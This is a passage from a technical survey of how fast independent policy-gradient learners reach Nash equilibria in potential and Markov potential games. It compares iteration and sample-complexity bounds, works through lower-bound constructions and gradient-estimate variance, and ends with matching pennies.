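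The barrier also shifts the point where learning settles, because it rewards agents for continuing to use bad actions. Reducing this bias requires a smaller λ, which slows learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, both regularised methods converged faster than their unregularised counterparts, but to slightly biased policies. The regularised natural gradient was also numerically unstable, because its exponent contains λ divided by the action's probability. Zhang and colleagues had to cap the absolute value of each entry of the update at 1.

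Alatur and colleagues leave open whether regularisation can remove c and the isolation assumption while keeping the √N.

### When the potential grows with the number of agents

With a shared reward between 0 and 1, φ_max is at most 1 for any number of agents. In congestion games, it can be much larger. Rosenthal gave the potential for these games in 1973. If each user of resource r receives v_r(k) when k agents use it, the potential is

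φ(a) = Σ_r [ v_r(1) + v_r(2) + … + v_r(n_r) ]

where n_r is the number of agents that choose r. When an agent leaves a resource with n users, the sum loses the term v_r(n), which is exactly what the agent was receiving. When it joins another resource, the sum gains the term that the agent now receives. The potential therefore changes by as much as the agent's payoff.

If each agent uses one resource, this sum has N terms. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and each driver on a road with k users receives 1 − k/100. The potential is 49.5 if everyone takes the same road and 74.5 if they split evenly. Subtracting a constant from a potential gives another valid potential, so we can centre it on zero, which gives φ_max = 12.5. For N drivers, φ_max is about N/8, although no driver receives more than 1.

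Both of Alatur and colleagues' bounds contain φ_max². If φ_max grows in proportion to N and c stays the same, the linear bound, for projected Q-ascent, grows as N³, and the square-root bound, for the natural policy gradient, grows as N^2.5. Doubling the number of drivers then multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by about 5.7. For 100 drivers and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 900 million updates and the second is 1.9 million divided by c.

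In some congestion games, the range of the potential grows only as the logarithm of N. This happens, for example, when the users of each resource split a fixed prize of 1, so that v_r(k) = 1/k. With 100 agents and two resources, the centred φ_max in this game is about 1.9.

Part of the N^2.5 comes from the method of proof. The error from agents moving at the same time depends on how much each agent misjudges its own actions. Alatur and colleagues bound this misjudgement using φ_max, but in a static game an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't misjudge an action by more than 1, however large the potential is. Sun and colleagues' bound for static games uses this fact and contains φ_max only once, so it grows as N^1.5 when φ_max grows as N. But it also depends on the suboptimality gap, which can be very small.

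### A bound with no explicit N

Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, proved a bound that does not grow with N at all if the agents share a reward. It applies to static games in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the potential lies between 0 and φ_max. Each agent receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is, and the update becomes

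πᵢ′(a) ∝ πᵢ(a)^(1 − ητ) exp(η Q̄ᵢ(a))

Each update multiplies the logarithm of the odds between two actions by the exponent 1 − ητ, so the agents give less and less weight to old payoffs, which would keep their full weight without the bonus.

With uniform initial policies, Cen and colleagues bound the number of updates by a quantity proportional to

min(√N, φ_max) φ_max / (τ² ε²)

for an ε-equilibrium of the game with the bonuses. A small bonus makes this close to an equilibrium of the original game. For an ε-Nash equilibrium, they set τ = ε/(2 log m), and the bound becomes proportional to min(√N, φ_max) φ_max/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. It contains neither c nor the assumption that fixed points are isolated, and the number of actions enters only through its logarithm.

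The minimum comes from two separate bounds on term B, the error from moving at once. One contains √N. The other contains φ_max instead, and a short calculation shows how N can drop out. Let rᵢ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of agent i's action, and let r = r₁ × … × r_N be the same ratio for the joint action. Then B is the average, over joint actions drawn from the old policies, of

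φ(a) [ (r − 1) − Σᵢ (rᵢ − 1) ]

Since log r = Σᵢ log rᵢ, the square bracket equals

(r − 1 − log r) − Σᵢ (rᵢ − 1 − log rᵢ)

Neither of these two parts is ever negative, because x − 1 is always at least log x. Both have the same average, KL(π ‖ π′), because KL divergence adds up over independent agents. If φ lies between 0 and φ_max, the error is therefore at most φ_max KL(π ‖ π′), with no factor of N. For the natural policy gradient, the expected gain A is at least KL(π ‖ π′)/η, so a step size of 1/(2φ_max) preserves at least half of it with any number of agents. (Cen and colleagues' version has 2φ_max in place of φ_max.)

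The drawback of their bound is the factor 1/ε⁴. For the example with 100 agents and a shared reward, their theorem gives about 27 million updates at ε = 0.1, close to the 28.8 million from the Euclidean bound for projected Q-ascent. With 10,000 agents at the same ε, their theorem still gives 27 million, while the Euclidean bound rises to 2.88 billion. But with 100 agents at ε = 0.01, their theorem gives about 270 billion, compared with 2.88 billion from the Euclidean bound.

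The experiment used four agents with 20 actions each and a random potential. With τ = 0.01, the agents quickly reached an equilibrium of the game with the bonuses, but the Nash gap in the original game stopped shrinking. With τ = 0.001, the gap became much smaller.

The table shows how the bounds grow with N if c, the accuracy, the suboptimality gap and the number of actions per agent stay fixed.

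| Result | Games covered | Growth if φ_max is fixed | Growth if φ_max is proportional to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues, projected Q-ascent | Markov potential games | N | N³ |
| Alatur and colleagues, natural policy gradient | Markov potential games | √N | N^2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with log barrier | Markov potential games | N | N² |
| Sun and colleagues, natural policy gradient | Static potential games | √N | N^1.5 |
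| Cen and colleagues, with entropy bonus | Static potential games | None | N^1.5 |

The calculation above doesn't need the entropy bonus or a static game. In a Markov potential game, we can replace φ(a) with the Q-value of the potential, which varies by at most 2φ_max/(1 − γ) within a state. A step size of (1 − γ)/(4φ_max) is then small enough for any N. The rest of Alatur and colleagues' proof appears to work unchanged, which would replace √N in their bound with the constant 4. This is a short calculation rather than a published theorem, and it doesn't remove c, but it suggests that for a fixed φ_max, the √N comes from the proof rather than the games.

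### The spiral

Recovering from one reversal takes about as long as the period that caused it. If each reversal leads to another, these delays multiply. Anagnostides and colleagues' 2026 exponential lower bound for two agents relies on this effect. They adapted a payoff matrix that Panageas and colleagues designed in 2023 for fictitious play, in which each agent plays whichever action would have earned the most in total so far.

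Here is a version with four actions per agent. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 chooses a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| R3 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| R4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Cells 3 to 9 form a spiral towards the centre. From each of cells 3 to 8, exactly one agent can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the cell with the next number. Cell 9 is the only equilibrium among them.

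Suppose the agents use fictitious play and start at 3, with every action except R1 and C1 ten points behind. R4 would earn 4 per round and R1 earns 3, so agent 1 switches after 10 rounds. Now C4 is better for agent 2 than C1, by 5 to 4. But during those 10 rounds C1 earned 30 points and C4 would have earned none, and C4 was already 10 behind. It has to catch up 40 points at one point per round, so agent 2 switches only after another 40 rounds. The next switches take longer and longer:

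| Payoff per round | Next switch | Rounds until the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | R1 to R4 | 10 |
| 4 | C1 to C4 | 40 |
| 5 | R4 to R2 | 200 |
| 6 | C4 to C2 | 1,200 |
| 7 | R2 to R3 | 8,400 |
| 8 | C2 to C3 | 67,200 |

The agents need 77,050 rounds to reach the equilibrium, although the game has only 16 joint actions. The waiting times grow like factorials because each new action earns nothing while the current one builds its lead.

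Anagnostides and colleagues' theorem covers a large family of rules called follow the regularised leader. Each agent chooses the policy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty, which encourages randomisation and is divided by the learning rate η. If the penalty is negative entropy and η is constant, the rule is multiplicative weights, which is the natural policy gradient in a game with one state. With m actions per agent, the agents can need 2^Ω(m log m) rounds to come within 1/(8m) of an equilibrium.

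Randomisation makes the proof harder, since an agent that mixes its actions might skip part of the spiral. Anagnostides and colleagues rule this out by showing that each agent completes its switch before the other starts to respond. They also have to bring the agents to the start of the spiral, because agents with uniform policies would quickly find the highest payoff. They therefore add a row and column with large negative payoffs, which put every other action far behind R1 and C1 in the first round.

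They also proved an upper bound using a similar mechanism. If agents take turns and change their policies only when they gain at least ε, the number of changes is at most the range of the potential divided by ε. For any learning rule with vanishing average regret, the wait before each change is at most C/ε times the number of rounds already played, where C is a constant. Compounding these waits over all the changes gives at most exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds.

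### Which step sizes does the lower bound cover?

The theorem covers learning rates η = 1/t^α in round t, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Follow the regularised leader gives the same update as the natural policy gradient only when α = 0, which makes the rate a constant 1. When α is above 0, the rate falls over time, and follow the regularised leader multiplies the total of past payoffs by the new, smaller rate, while the natural policy gradient applies each step size only to the current payoffs.

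A step size of 1 is far too large for the upper bound to apply in this game. For two agents, Alatur and colleagues prescribe a step size of 1/(2√2 φ_max), or about 0.35/φ_max. With 11 actions per agent, the construction's largest penalty is about 3.3 million, so the prescribed step size is about 0.0000001.

Lowering the rate in the construction doesn't remove this difference. A constant rate below 1 is equivalent to a rate of 1 with a proportionally larger penalty on certainty, and the theorem allows that. But the negative payoffs must then grow by the same factor, so η φ_max stays in the millions instead of falling to 0.35. With the prescribed step size, the first update would change the odds between R1 and most other actions by less than 2%. The agents' strategies would remain almost uniform and never get near the start of the spiral.

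Anagnostides and colleagues also sketch a version with payoffs between −1 and 1, which replaces the large penalties with many extra actions. The prescribed step size would then be about 0.35, much closer to 1. However, their proof relies on almost all actions being far behind after the first round, and payoffs between −1 and 1 can't put an action more than 2 points behind in one round. They don't explain how to fill this gap.

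The lower bound therefore doesn't show that c becomes exponentially small at the step size that the upper bound prescribes. If two agents using that step size stayed more than ε from equilibrium for T updates, the upper bound would imply that c is below 17/(Tε²) when φ_max = 1. An exponentially long run would therefore require an exponentially small c, but these results don't include such a run.

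At a learning rate of 1, c does become tiny. In the example with four actions, C3 is 67,200 points behind when it becomes agent 2's best action, so multiplicative weights would give it a probability of around e^−67,200. 1/c then has more than 29,000 digits, but the wait is only 67,200 rounds. Even in a game designed to make learning slow, the delay is closer to log(1/c) than to 1/c.

### The snake in the box

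With many agents, the path can be much longer. If each of N agents has two actions, the joint actions are the corners of an N-dimensional cube, and an edge connects two corners if one agent can move between them by switching. A snake in the box is a path along the edges that never comes next to an earlier part of itself. Each corner on the path has only its predecessor and its successor as neighbours on the path. With three agents, one such path is

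000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110

Anagnostides and colleagues give every agent a payoff equal to the corner's position on the path, from 1 to 5 in this case, and 0 at corners off the path. At each corner before the last, exactly one agent can gain by switching, and that switch leads only to the next corner. In 1969, Evdokimov proved that such a path can include a constant fraction of all 2ᴺ corners.

Under fictitious play, the agents spend at least (k − 1)! rounds at position k, so the total is doubly exponential in N. The proof differs from the one for the spiral because an agent with only two actions has to keep returning to old ones, and some past payoffs then favour the switch. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the most recent rounds outweigh those payoffs.

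This result has little bearing on ordinary accuracies, because once the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each switch gains only an exponentially small amount. For the same reason, a long hidden path in a game with a potential does not slow learning at ordinary accuracies. At accuracies as fine as these gains, other methods are also slow, but far less so. Cen and colleagues' 1/ε⁴ bound then grows roughly as 16ᴺ, which is exponential but not doubly exponential.

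Fictitious play is also the limit of follow-the-regularised-leader as the learning rate goes to infinity, so it is even further from the prescribed step size than the spiral. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether the doubly exponential bound holds for small learning rates. Agents that randomise could bypass the path.

### Methods that don't stall on old payoffs

Projected gradient ascent avoids these delays because it doesn't keep a running total. Once an action's probability reaches zero, further bad results can't lower it, and it starts to rise as soon as the action becomes the best one. On the four-action spiral, Alatur and colleagues' step size for projected Q-ascent is 1/288, so each switch takes at most about 576 updates. The agents therefore get from 3 to 9 in roughly 3,500 updates instead of 77,050.

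This depends on whether the agent projects onto the valid probabilities after every update or keeps the unprojected total. The Euclidean distance alone doesn't explain it, because the exponential lower bound also covers the Euclidean version of follow the regularised leader, which adds up all past payoffs and then projects the total.

Regret matching stalls for the same reason. Anagnostides and colleagues' 2025 lower bound uses a similar spiral with two agents that share a reward. Regret matching then needs m^Ω(m) rounds to approximate a Nash equilibrium, even when it starts from uniform policies and the required accuracy shrinks only polynomially in m. In the same games, the average record of play takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing to a fixed policy in advance. Regret can therefore vanish quickly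 even when convergence to a Nash equilibrium is slow.

The resets in regret matching⁺ remove the delay, much as a projection does. The 1/ε⁴ bound for regret matching⁺ improves to 1/ε² if the regrets stay bounded. With simultaneous updates, however, the 1/ε⁴ bound requires suitably chosen initial regrets. If the regrets start at zero, as they usually do, the proved bound is of order 1/ε⁸. These rates give only the dependence on ε, and the growth with N is in the constants.

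### Does any lower bound match √N?

None of these lower bounds shows that the natural policy gradient needs at least √N updates at a fixed accuracy. The spiral has only two agents, and its difficulty grows with the number of actions. The snake has many agents, but its bound applies to fictitious play at exponentially small accuracies.

A simple game produces the √N growth at the prescribed step size. Suppose all agents share a reward of 1 if agent 1 chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Starting from uniform policies, agent 1 raises the logarithm of its odds of choosing A by η = 1/(2√N) per update. The average Nash gap falls to 0.1 after about 14√N updates, or 140 for 100 agents and 1,400 for 10,000. This growth comes entirely from the step size, which was chosen for N agents. Agent 1 is effectively alone in this game and would learn faster with a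 larger step.

A real lower bound would need a game in which larger steps fail. The go-or-wait game is an example for projected Q-ascent, because a first step much above 5/N makes the agents collide. These papers give no comparable example for the natural policy gradient with a bounded potential. In static games where the agents share a reward between 0 and 1, no such example can exist, because Cen and colleagues' inequality shows that without the entropy bonus, a step size of 1/4 never lowers the reward, however many agents there are.

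## What changes when agents must estimate their gradients from play?

Without exact gradients, an agent must estimate its averaged Q-values from its own rewards. These estimates are noisy because the agent and all the others randomise their actions.

### Estimating an averaged Q-value

In a game with one state, an agent picks action a with probability π(a) and receives a reward r. Its importance-weighted estimate is r/π(a) for the action it picked and 0 for every other action. This is right on average, since π(a) × Q̄(a)/π(a) = Q̄(a). The agent doesn't need to know what the others did, because they draw their actions from their current policies and Q̄ is the average reward over those draws.

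In a game with states, the agent needs the discounted return instead of a single reward. It can estimate this return by ending play after each step with probability 1 − γ and adding up the rewards without discounting. Play reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the sum equals the discounted return on average.

Agents need many plays to estimate the value of an action they rarely take. In the go-or-wait game with 50 agents that each go with probability 0.001, an agent's estimate for going from a single play is 1,000 if it goes alone and 0 otherwise. The true value is 0.952, but the variance of the estimate is about 951, so the agent needs about 95,000 plays to bring the standard error down to 0.1. If it instead averages its rewards over only the plays in which it went, it needs about five such plays for the same precision, or about 4,600 plays in total. With exact values, these agents came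 close to equilibrium in 20 updates.

Etesami uses a centred version of the importance-weighted estimate:

Âᵢ(a) = r × ( 1{agent i picked a}/πᵢ(a) − 1 )

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Its average is the averaged advantage. The variance still grows as 1/πᵢ(a), so Etesami's algorithms keep every probability above a fixed floor.

### Noise from the other agents

Deep reinforcement learning usually estimates the policy gradient directly. If R is the return and uᵢ(aᵢ) is the gradient of log πᵢ(aᵢ) with respect to the agent's parameters, then R uᵢ(aᵢ) is an unbiased estimate. Suppose the game has one state and the joint action determines the return. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the estimate in two:

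Var(R uᵢ) = Var( Q̄ᵢ(aᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ) ) + E[ ‖uᵢ(aᵢ)‖² Var(R | aᵢ) ]

The first part comes from agent i's own exploration and would remain even if the agent knew its averaged Q-values. The second comes from the other agents, whose random actions change the return even when agent i's action stays the same.

If the return is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent, the contributions are independent and their variances add up. With equal variances, the whole expression becomes

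Var(R uᵢ) = σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) quantified how the number of agents and their exploration contribute to this variance. For returns that aren't sums, the Efron–Stein inequality still gives an upper bound with N − 1 terms, one for the noise each other agent adds when everyone else's actions are fixed. The true variance may be far smaller than this bound.

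A standard way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline from the return. This leaves the average of the estimate unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes the variance, and it improved existing methods on StarCraft battles and simulated robots. An independent learner can't use a baseline that depends on the other agents' actions, because it can't see them. It can subtract its average return in the current state, but that average doesn't change with what the others did on a given play, so the noise from their actions remains.

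### When does the noise grow?

Suppose 101 agents each choose A or B with equal probability, and all receive a reward equal to the number of agents that chose A. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1, while the other 100 agents add noise with a standard deviation of 5. The number of plays an agent needs to detect the effect of its own choice grows in proportion to the number of agents, N.

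If the reward is the fraction of agents that chose A, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, but the agent's own effect has shrunk to 0.0099, so it is as hard to detect as before. If ε = 0.01, however, the agent no longer needs to detect it, because no agent can gain more than 0.0099 by switching. Every joint policy is therefore already an ε-Nash equilibrium, including the one in which everybody chooses B and the reward is 0 instead of the maximum of 1. Scaling down a reward to keep it bounded can thus make the guarantee easier to meet but nearly worthless.

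In some other games with bounded rewards, each agent's effect stays large as agents are added, and the noise doesn't grow. The reward in the go-or-wait game lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 for any number of agents, yet an agent can gain 0.5 by going. Variance grows linearly when returns add up many agents' contributions, but not in multi-agent learning in general.

### Measuring the variance

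*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measures the variance of gradient estimates in a congestion game that is played once. Each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources. If resource k has capacity cₖ and carries xₖ units, the shared reward is −Σₖ xₖ²/cₖ. The capacities are random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, and the agents follow fixed random policies. The exact gradient has a closed form in this game, so Yang and Liu could compare it with estimates from 4,000 sampled joint actions. They repeated the comparison for five draws of the capacities and policies at each value of N.

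The variance per agent rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This growth, which Yang and Liu call almost linear, is slightly faster than linear, since 300 times as many agents produced 640 times the variance. Part of the excess comes from the action sets, which grow with the number of agents. With more actions, a random policy puts less probability on each one, which makes uᵢ longer on average.

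The reward in this game is a total over N resources, so the split predicts that the variance will grow. Dividing the reward by N would make the variance fall from 0.36 with 5 agents to 0.0025 with 1,500, but it would also shrink the gradient.

A different payment scheme avoids the problem without weakening the agents' incentives. Each agent using resource k pays (2xₖ − 1)/cₖ instead of the total cost, where xₖ is the resource's total load. By Rosenthal's formula, the potential for these payments is the sum of (1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2xₖ − 1))/cₖ over the resources. The first xₖ odd numbers add up to xₖ², so this potential equals the total cost, and each agent's gradient stays the same. But each agent's payment now depends only on the load of its own resource, which averages at most about 2, so the noise no longer grows with N as it did when every agent's payment depended on the whole system.

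### Replacing the noisy signal with a model

Yang and Liu propose a method that uses engineering knowledge to reduce the noise. For many systems, an analytical model can compute an efficient state in advance. In cloud computing, this might be the state in which every server carries a load proportional to its capacity. The method measures the squared distance between the actual state and this reference, then calculates how each agent's action changed that distance. If an agent put a job on an overloaded server, the method pushes the agent away from that choice. The push depends mainly on that server's load, so it contains little noise from the rest of the system.

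Each agent follows the sum of 1 − w times the usual gradient estimate and w times the guidance. In the congestion game, the variance of the guidance levels off at about 2 once there are 100 agents.

Yang and Liu prove that the best choice of w keeps the variance of the combination bounded for any N. But the best w approaches 1 as N grows, so the agents almost ignore their rewards. With w fixed at 0.9, the usual estimate still contributes 0.1² × 5,700 = 57 to the variance in the congestion game with 1,500 agents. This contribution is a hundred times smaller than the usual estimate's own variance, but it still grows linearly with N.

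This matters for their convergence theorem, which guarantees convergence in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε³, regardless of N. The theorem fixes w but uses the variance bound for the best w. It also assumes that the curvature of the objective doesn't grow with N, although it does in the go-or-wait game. Finally, it assumes gradient domination, which means that the gradient is zero only where the reward is at its maximum. The go-or-wait game violates this too, because the gradient is zero at the symmetric equilibrium, where the reward is 0.608 instead of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning time is independent of N in general, though it may describe some engineering systems well.

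### Deep independent learners

Most early experiments with deep independent learners used StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO could match or beat methods with centralised training in these battles. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common deep learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. We can't isolate the effect of N from these results, because maps with more agents also have different units and opponents.

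Yang and Liu varied the number of agents within one family of tasks. In their cloud-scheduling simulation, N agents assign arriving jobs to N servers of 12 types. Jobs vary widely in size, and the arrival rate changes over time. All agents share a reward that penalises queues and energy use. Yang and Liu compared their method with independent PPO and with MAPPO, a version of PPO that trains a central value function. They ran each method with five random seeds, training the two PPO baselines for 500 episodes and their own method for 200.

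| Agents | Guided method | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All three comparable | | |
| 5 | −10.97 | −23.04 | −21.63 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −28.71 | −29.40 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The guided method had a large advantage over independent learners because it was given the server capacities, the total workload and a formula for the efficient state during training. The comparison therefore shows how much a good model can help, but not that independent learning becomes impossible at ten agents.

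It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from noise between agents, because each agent chooses among N servers and the action sets therefore grow with N too. The "independent" agents also share one set of parameters, with an index identifying the acting agent, so each agent's experience changes every other agent's policy, which strict independent learning doesn't allow.

The models in this comparison were linear because neural networks failed to learn competitive policies with the PPO baselines. Yang and Liu made about 20 attempts with two or five agents. When they updated the networks often, the value estimates improved, but the policies became nearly deterministic and performed poorly within 50 to 70 episodes. With fewer updates, the policies stayed random enough, but the value function explained at most 30% of the variance in returns. An intermediate setting oscillated for 1,000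 episodes. Some of these failures occurred with only two agents, where each agent faces noise from just one other. Yang and Liu also attribute the failures to the varied servers, uneven workloads and changing arrival rates.

The guided method did use neural networks when scaled to 1,500 agents. It came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average, both in cloud scheduling and in a task where the agents control power generators. In cloud scheduling with 200 or more agents, it slightly outperformed a central heuristic that places each job on the fullest server with enough room. But with 50 or more agents, each agent chose only a group of servers, and the same heuristic picked the server within the group.

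Counting episodes also hides how much data each one supplies. An episode supplied about 120,000 samples to the shared network with 10 agents and up to 440,000 with 100 or more. We therefore can't use a constant episode count for a shared network to infer how long 1,500 separate learners would take.

### How many samples do the theorems require?

The first sample bounds for Markov potential games appeared alongside the first iteration bounds. In 2021, Leonardos and colleagues proved a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁶. In 2022, Ding and colleagues obtained 1/ε⁵. That same year, Mao and colleagues obtained 1/ε^4.5 for games of fixed length, using a momentum term that reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce variance.

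Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, proved a bound of order T^(4/5) on the sum of the Nash gaps over T rounds, compared with T^(5/6) for the best earlier result of this kind that they cite. Dividing by T gives an average gap of order T^(−1/5), so reaching an average gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ rounds. The agents don't need to know the mismatch coefficient, and each agent's regret stays low while it learns. The algorithm is a variant of Frank–Wolfe, which moves the policy part of the way towards the action that currently looks best and so needs no projection.

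These powers of ε leave out the number of agents, N. A rough calculation for a static game shows how N enters. Each agent has m actions, all agents share a reward between 0 and 1, and they learn by projected gradient ascent with importance-weighted estimates.

1. **Exploration.** Each agent keeps all its probabilities above ε/(2m). This costs it at most ε/2 compared with its best response.
2. **Noise per agent.** The variance for one action is at most 1/π(a), which is at most 2m/ε. Adding up all m actions gives 2m²/ε.
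3. **Noise from all agents.** The potential depends on everyone's update, so the errors of all N agents count, for a total of 2Nm²/ε. Averaging over B plays divides this by B.
4. **Plays per update.** Updates keep making progress if the remaining error is below about ε², which requires B to be about Nm²/ε³.
5. **Total.** As with exact gradients, the agents need about Nm/ε² updates. Multiplying by B gives N²m³/ε⁵ plays.

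This bound has the same power of ε as Ding and colleagues' bound, and it grows as N². One factor of N comes from the smaller steps that prevent collisions, and the other comes from the accumulated errors of N estimates. If the estimates were exact, only the factor from the smaller steps would remain. This is an upper bound for one simple method, and other methods may need fewer plays.

### Freezing policies while collecting data

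Etesami's September 2026 bounds hold with high probability, whereas many earlier bounds hold only on average. In each period of the first of two algorithms, all agents keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state a set number of times. Each agent then averages its centred estimates for each state, cuts off extreme values, and makes a natural policy gradient update that keeps every action's probability above a minimum.

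After T such periods, the Nash regret is of order T^(−1/4), plus error terms that don't shrink with T. Longer runs use smaller step sizes and need more visits per period, so the first term shrinks more slowly when measured in single steps of play. After K steps of play, it is of order K^(−1/6), so making this part of the bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many steps.

If the estimates have a fixed bias, the factor in front of T^(−1/4) grows at most as N^(5/6). The number of periods needed grows as the fourth power of this factor, so at most as N^(10/3). But the factor also grows as the bias and the deviation α from an exact potential shrink, and it would be infinite if both were zero.

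We can fix this for exact potential games. Such a game is also a near-potential game for every positive α, so we can choose α small enough to keep its error term below ε. The theorem then requires a number of periods proportional to N⁴m²/ε⁶. Etesami also gives another choice of parameters with regret of order N^(2/3) m^(1/3) T^(−1/6), which leads to the same number of periods. Each period needs about N²m²/ε³ visits to every state, so the number of steps grows as N⁶m⁴/ε⁹, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by 64.

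These high powers come partly from the error caused by agents updating at the same time. Etesami bounds this error by a term that grows with the number of pairs of agents, N², and doesn't use the KL-divergence argument that reduced N to √N for exact gradients.

### Learning from every step

Etesami's second algorithm never freezes the policies. At each step, every agent observes the state, acts, receives one sample and immediately updates its policy for that state. One sample is extremely noisy, so the agent keeps a running average of its estimates for each state and uses that average in the update.

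The running average goes out of date because the agents change their policies in other states before play returns to a given state. Giving more weight to new samples keeps the average more current but makes it noisier. Etesami's proof balances these two errors. It requires that every state be likely to recur within a bounded number of steps, and that policy updates be small enough that little changes between visits.

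The resulting Nash regret is of order T^(−2/15), where T now counts single steps. This is the first explicit rate for fully online independent learning in this class of games. Maheshwari and colleagues had earlier proved that a similar protocol converges in the limit, but without giving a rate.

When there are more agents than actions per agent, the factor in front grows as N√m. The number of steps is therefore proportional to (N√m/ε)^7.5. With 10 agents and ε = 0.1, N/ε is 100, which alone contributes a factor of 100^7.5 = 10¹⁵.

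| Etesami's algorithm | Games and estimates | Unit counted | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policies | Fixed estimation bias | Periods | N^(10/3) m^(4/3)/ε⁴ |
| Frozen policies | Exact potential, no bias | Periods | N⁴ m²/ε⁶ |
| Frozen policies | Exact potential, no bias | Steps | N⁶ m⁴/ε⁹ |
| Fully online | Exact potential, no bias, N > m | Steps | N^7.5 m^3.75/ε^7.5 |

The table omits logarithms and factors for the discount and for how often play visits each state. The last of these factors may also change with N. In the first row, ε refers only to the part of the regret that shrinks with T, because the bias adds an error that does not shrink. The last two rows show that, for exact potential games, the fully online bound has a better dependence on ε, even though its stated rate looks worse.

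Both algorithms also have an error that more play can't remove. Let δ be the largest change that one agent's action can cause in the probabilities of the next state, and let L = γδ/(1 − γ). The regret bound includes a term proportional to L(1 + L)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and leaving out the constant, this term is 17.1, while no Nash gap can exceed 10. It falls below 1 only when δ is about 0.01 or less. This is plausible in a large traffic network, where one driver barely affects the next state, but with ten robots in a small room the bound may guarantee nothing.

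### Why the square-root theorem doesn't carry over

Alatur and colleagues' bound of order √N/(cε²) requires c, the probability of the best action, to stay above zero. Isolated fixed points guarantee this when the gradients are exact. Updates based on estimated gradients are noisy and don't follow the same path, so an unlucky series of samples can push that probability arbitrarily close to zero.

A single sample can shift an agent's policy sharply toward the worse action. For 50 agents with φ_max = 1 and γ = 0, the theorem's step size is 0.071. Suppose an agent has two actions, picks the one with probability 0.01 and receives a reward of 1. Its importance-weighted estimate is 100, so the update multiplies the odds of that action by e^7.1, or about 1,200. The action's probability jumps from 1% to 92%, even if the other action is better. Averaging many plays before each update makes such jumps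 rarer but can't rule them out, because a long run of unrepresentative samples is still possible.

A floor on the probabilities guarantees a positive c. If the floor is about ε/m, so that exploration reduces payoffs by no more than about ε, then 1/c is about m/ε. The number of updates would then become √N m/ε³, if the rest of the proof still works with the floor.

The noise then brings back another factor of N. Each update raises the potential by about cηε², while the estimation errors of N agents can lower it by about ηNm/B, where B is the number of plays per update. To make progress, the agents need B to be about Nm/(cε²), or Nm²/ε³. Multiplying by the number of updates gives N^1.5 m³/ε⁶ plays, which is a rough estimate, not a theorem. A similar estimate for projected gradient ascent was N²m³/ε⁵, so the natural policy gradient would have the smaller bound only when N is greater than about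 1/ε². This threshold is about 100 agents for ε = 0.1 and about 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

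## What can independent learners reach when the game has no potential function?

In a Markov potential game, small enough steps keep raising the potential. Because the potential is bounded, this limits how many updates the agents need to get close to an equilibrium. When one agent's gain can be another's loss, there may be no single function that their updates keep raising. The agents can then keep learning forever without coming near an equilibrium, however small their steps are.

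### Matching pennies

Two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 receives 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 receives the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both play heads with probability 1/2.

Write x and y for how far the agents' probabilities of heads lie above 1/2. Agent 1's averaged Q-values are 2y for heads and −2y for tails, and agent 2's are −2x and 2x. Projected Q-ascent with step size η therefore gives

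x′ = x + 2ηy and y′ = y − 2ηx

Squaring and adding these gives x′² + y′² = (1 + 4η²)(x² + y²), so every update takes the agents further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they spiral outwards:

| Updates | Agent 1 plays heads | Agent 2 plays heads | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.383 | 0.233 |
| 16 | 0.363 | 0.502 | 0.272 |
| 24 | 0.504 | 0.660 | 0.317 |
| 32 | 0.687 | 0.494 | 0.370 |

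After 86 updates, agent 2's probability of heads reaches 1. From then on, the agents circle along the edge of the possible policies, and the Nash gap stays above 0.6. A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, because one full circle multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about e^(2πη), which is 1.87 for η = 0.1 and 1.06 for η = 0.01.

### Two learning speeds

Daskalakis and colleagues made two agents with opposed rewards converge by having one learn much more slowly than the other. The fast agent stays close to its best response, so the slow agent is in effect improving its own worst-case value. This value depends only on the slow agent's policy and serves in place of a potential function.

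Suppose agent 2's learning steps in matching pennies are 10,000 times smaller than agent 1's. If agent 2 plays heads slightly too often, agent 1 soon plays heads all the time, which pushes agent 2's probability of heads back towards 1/2. That probability ends up within about 0.005 of 1/2. Agent 1's probability of heads keeps swinging between 0 and 1, so only agent 2 has learned its equilibrium policy.

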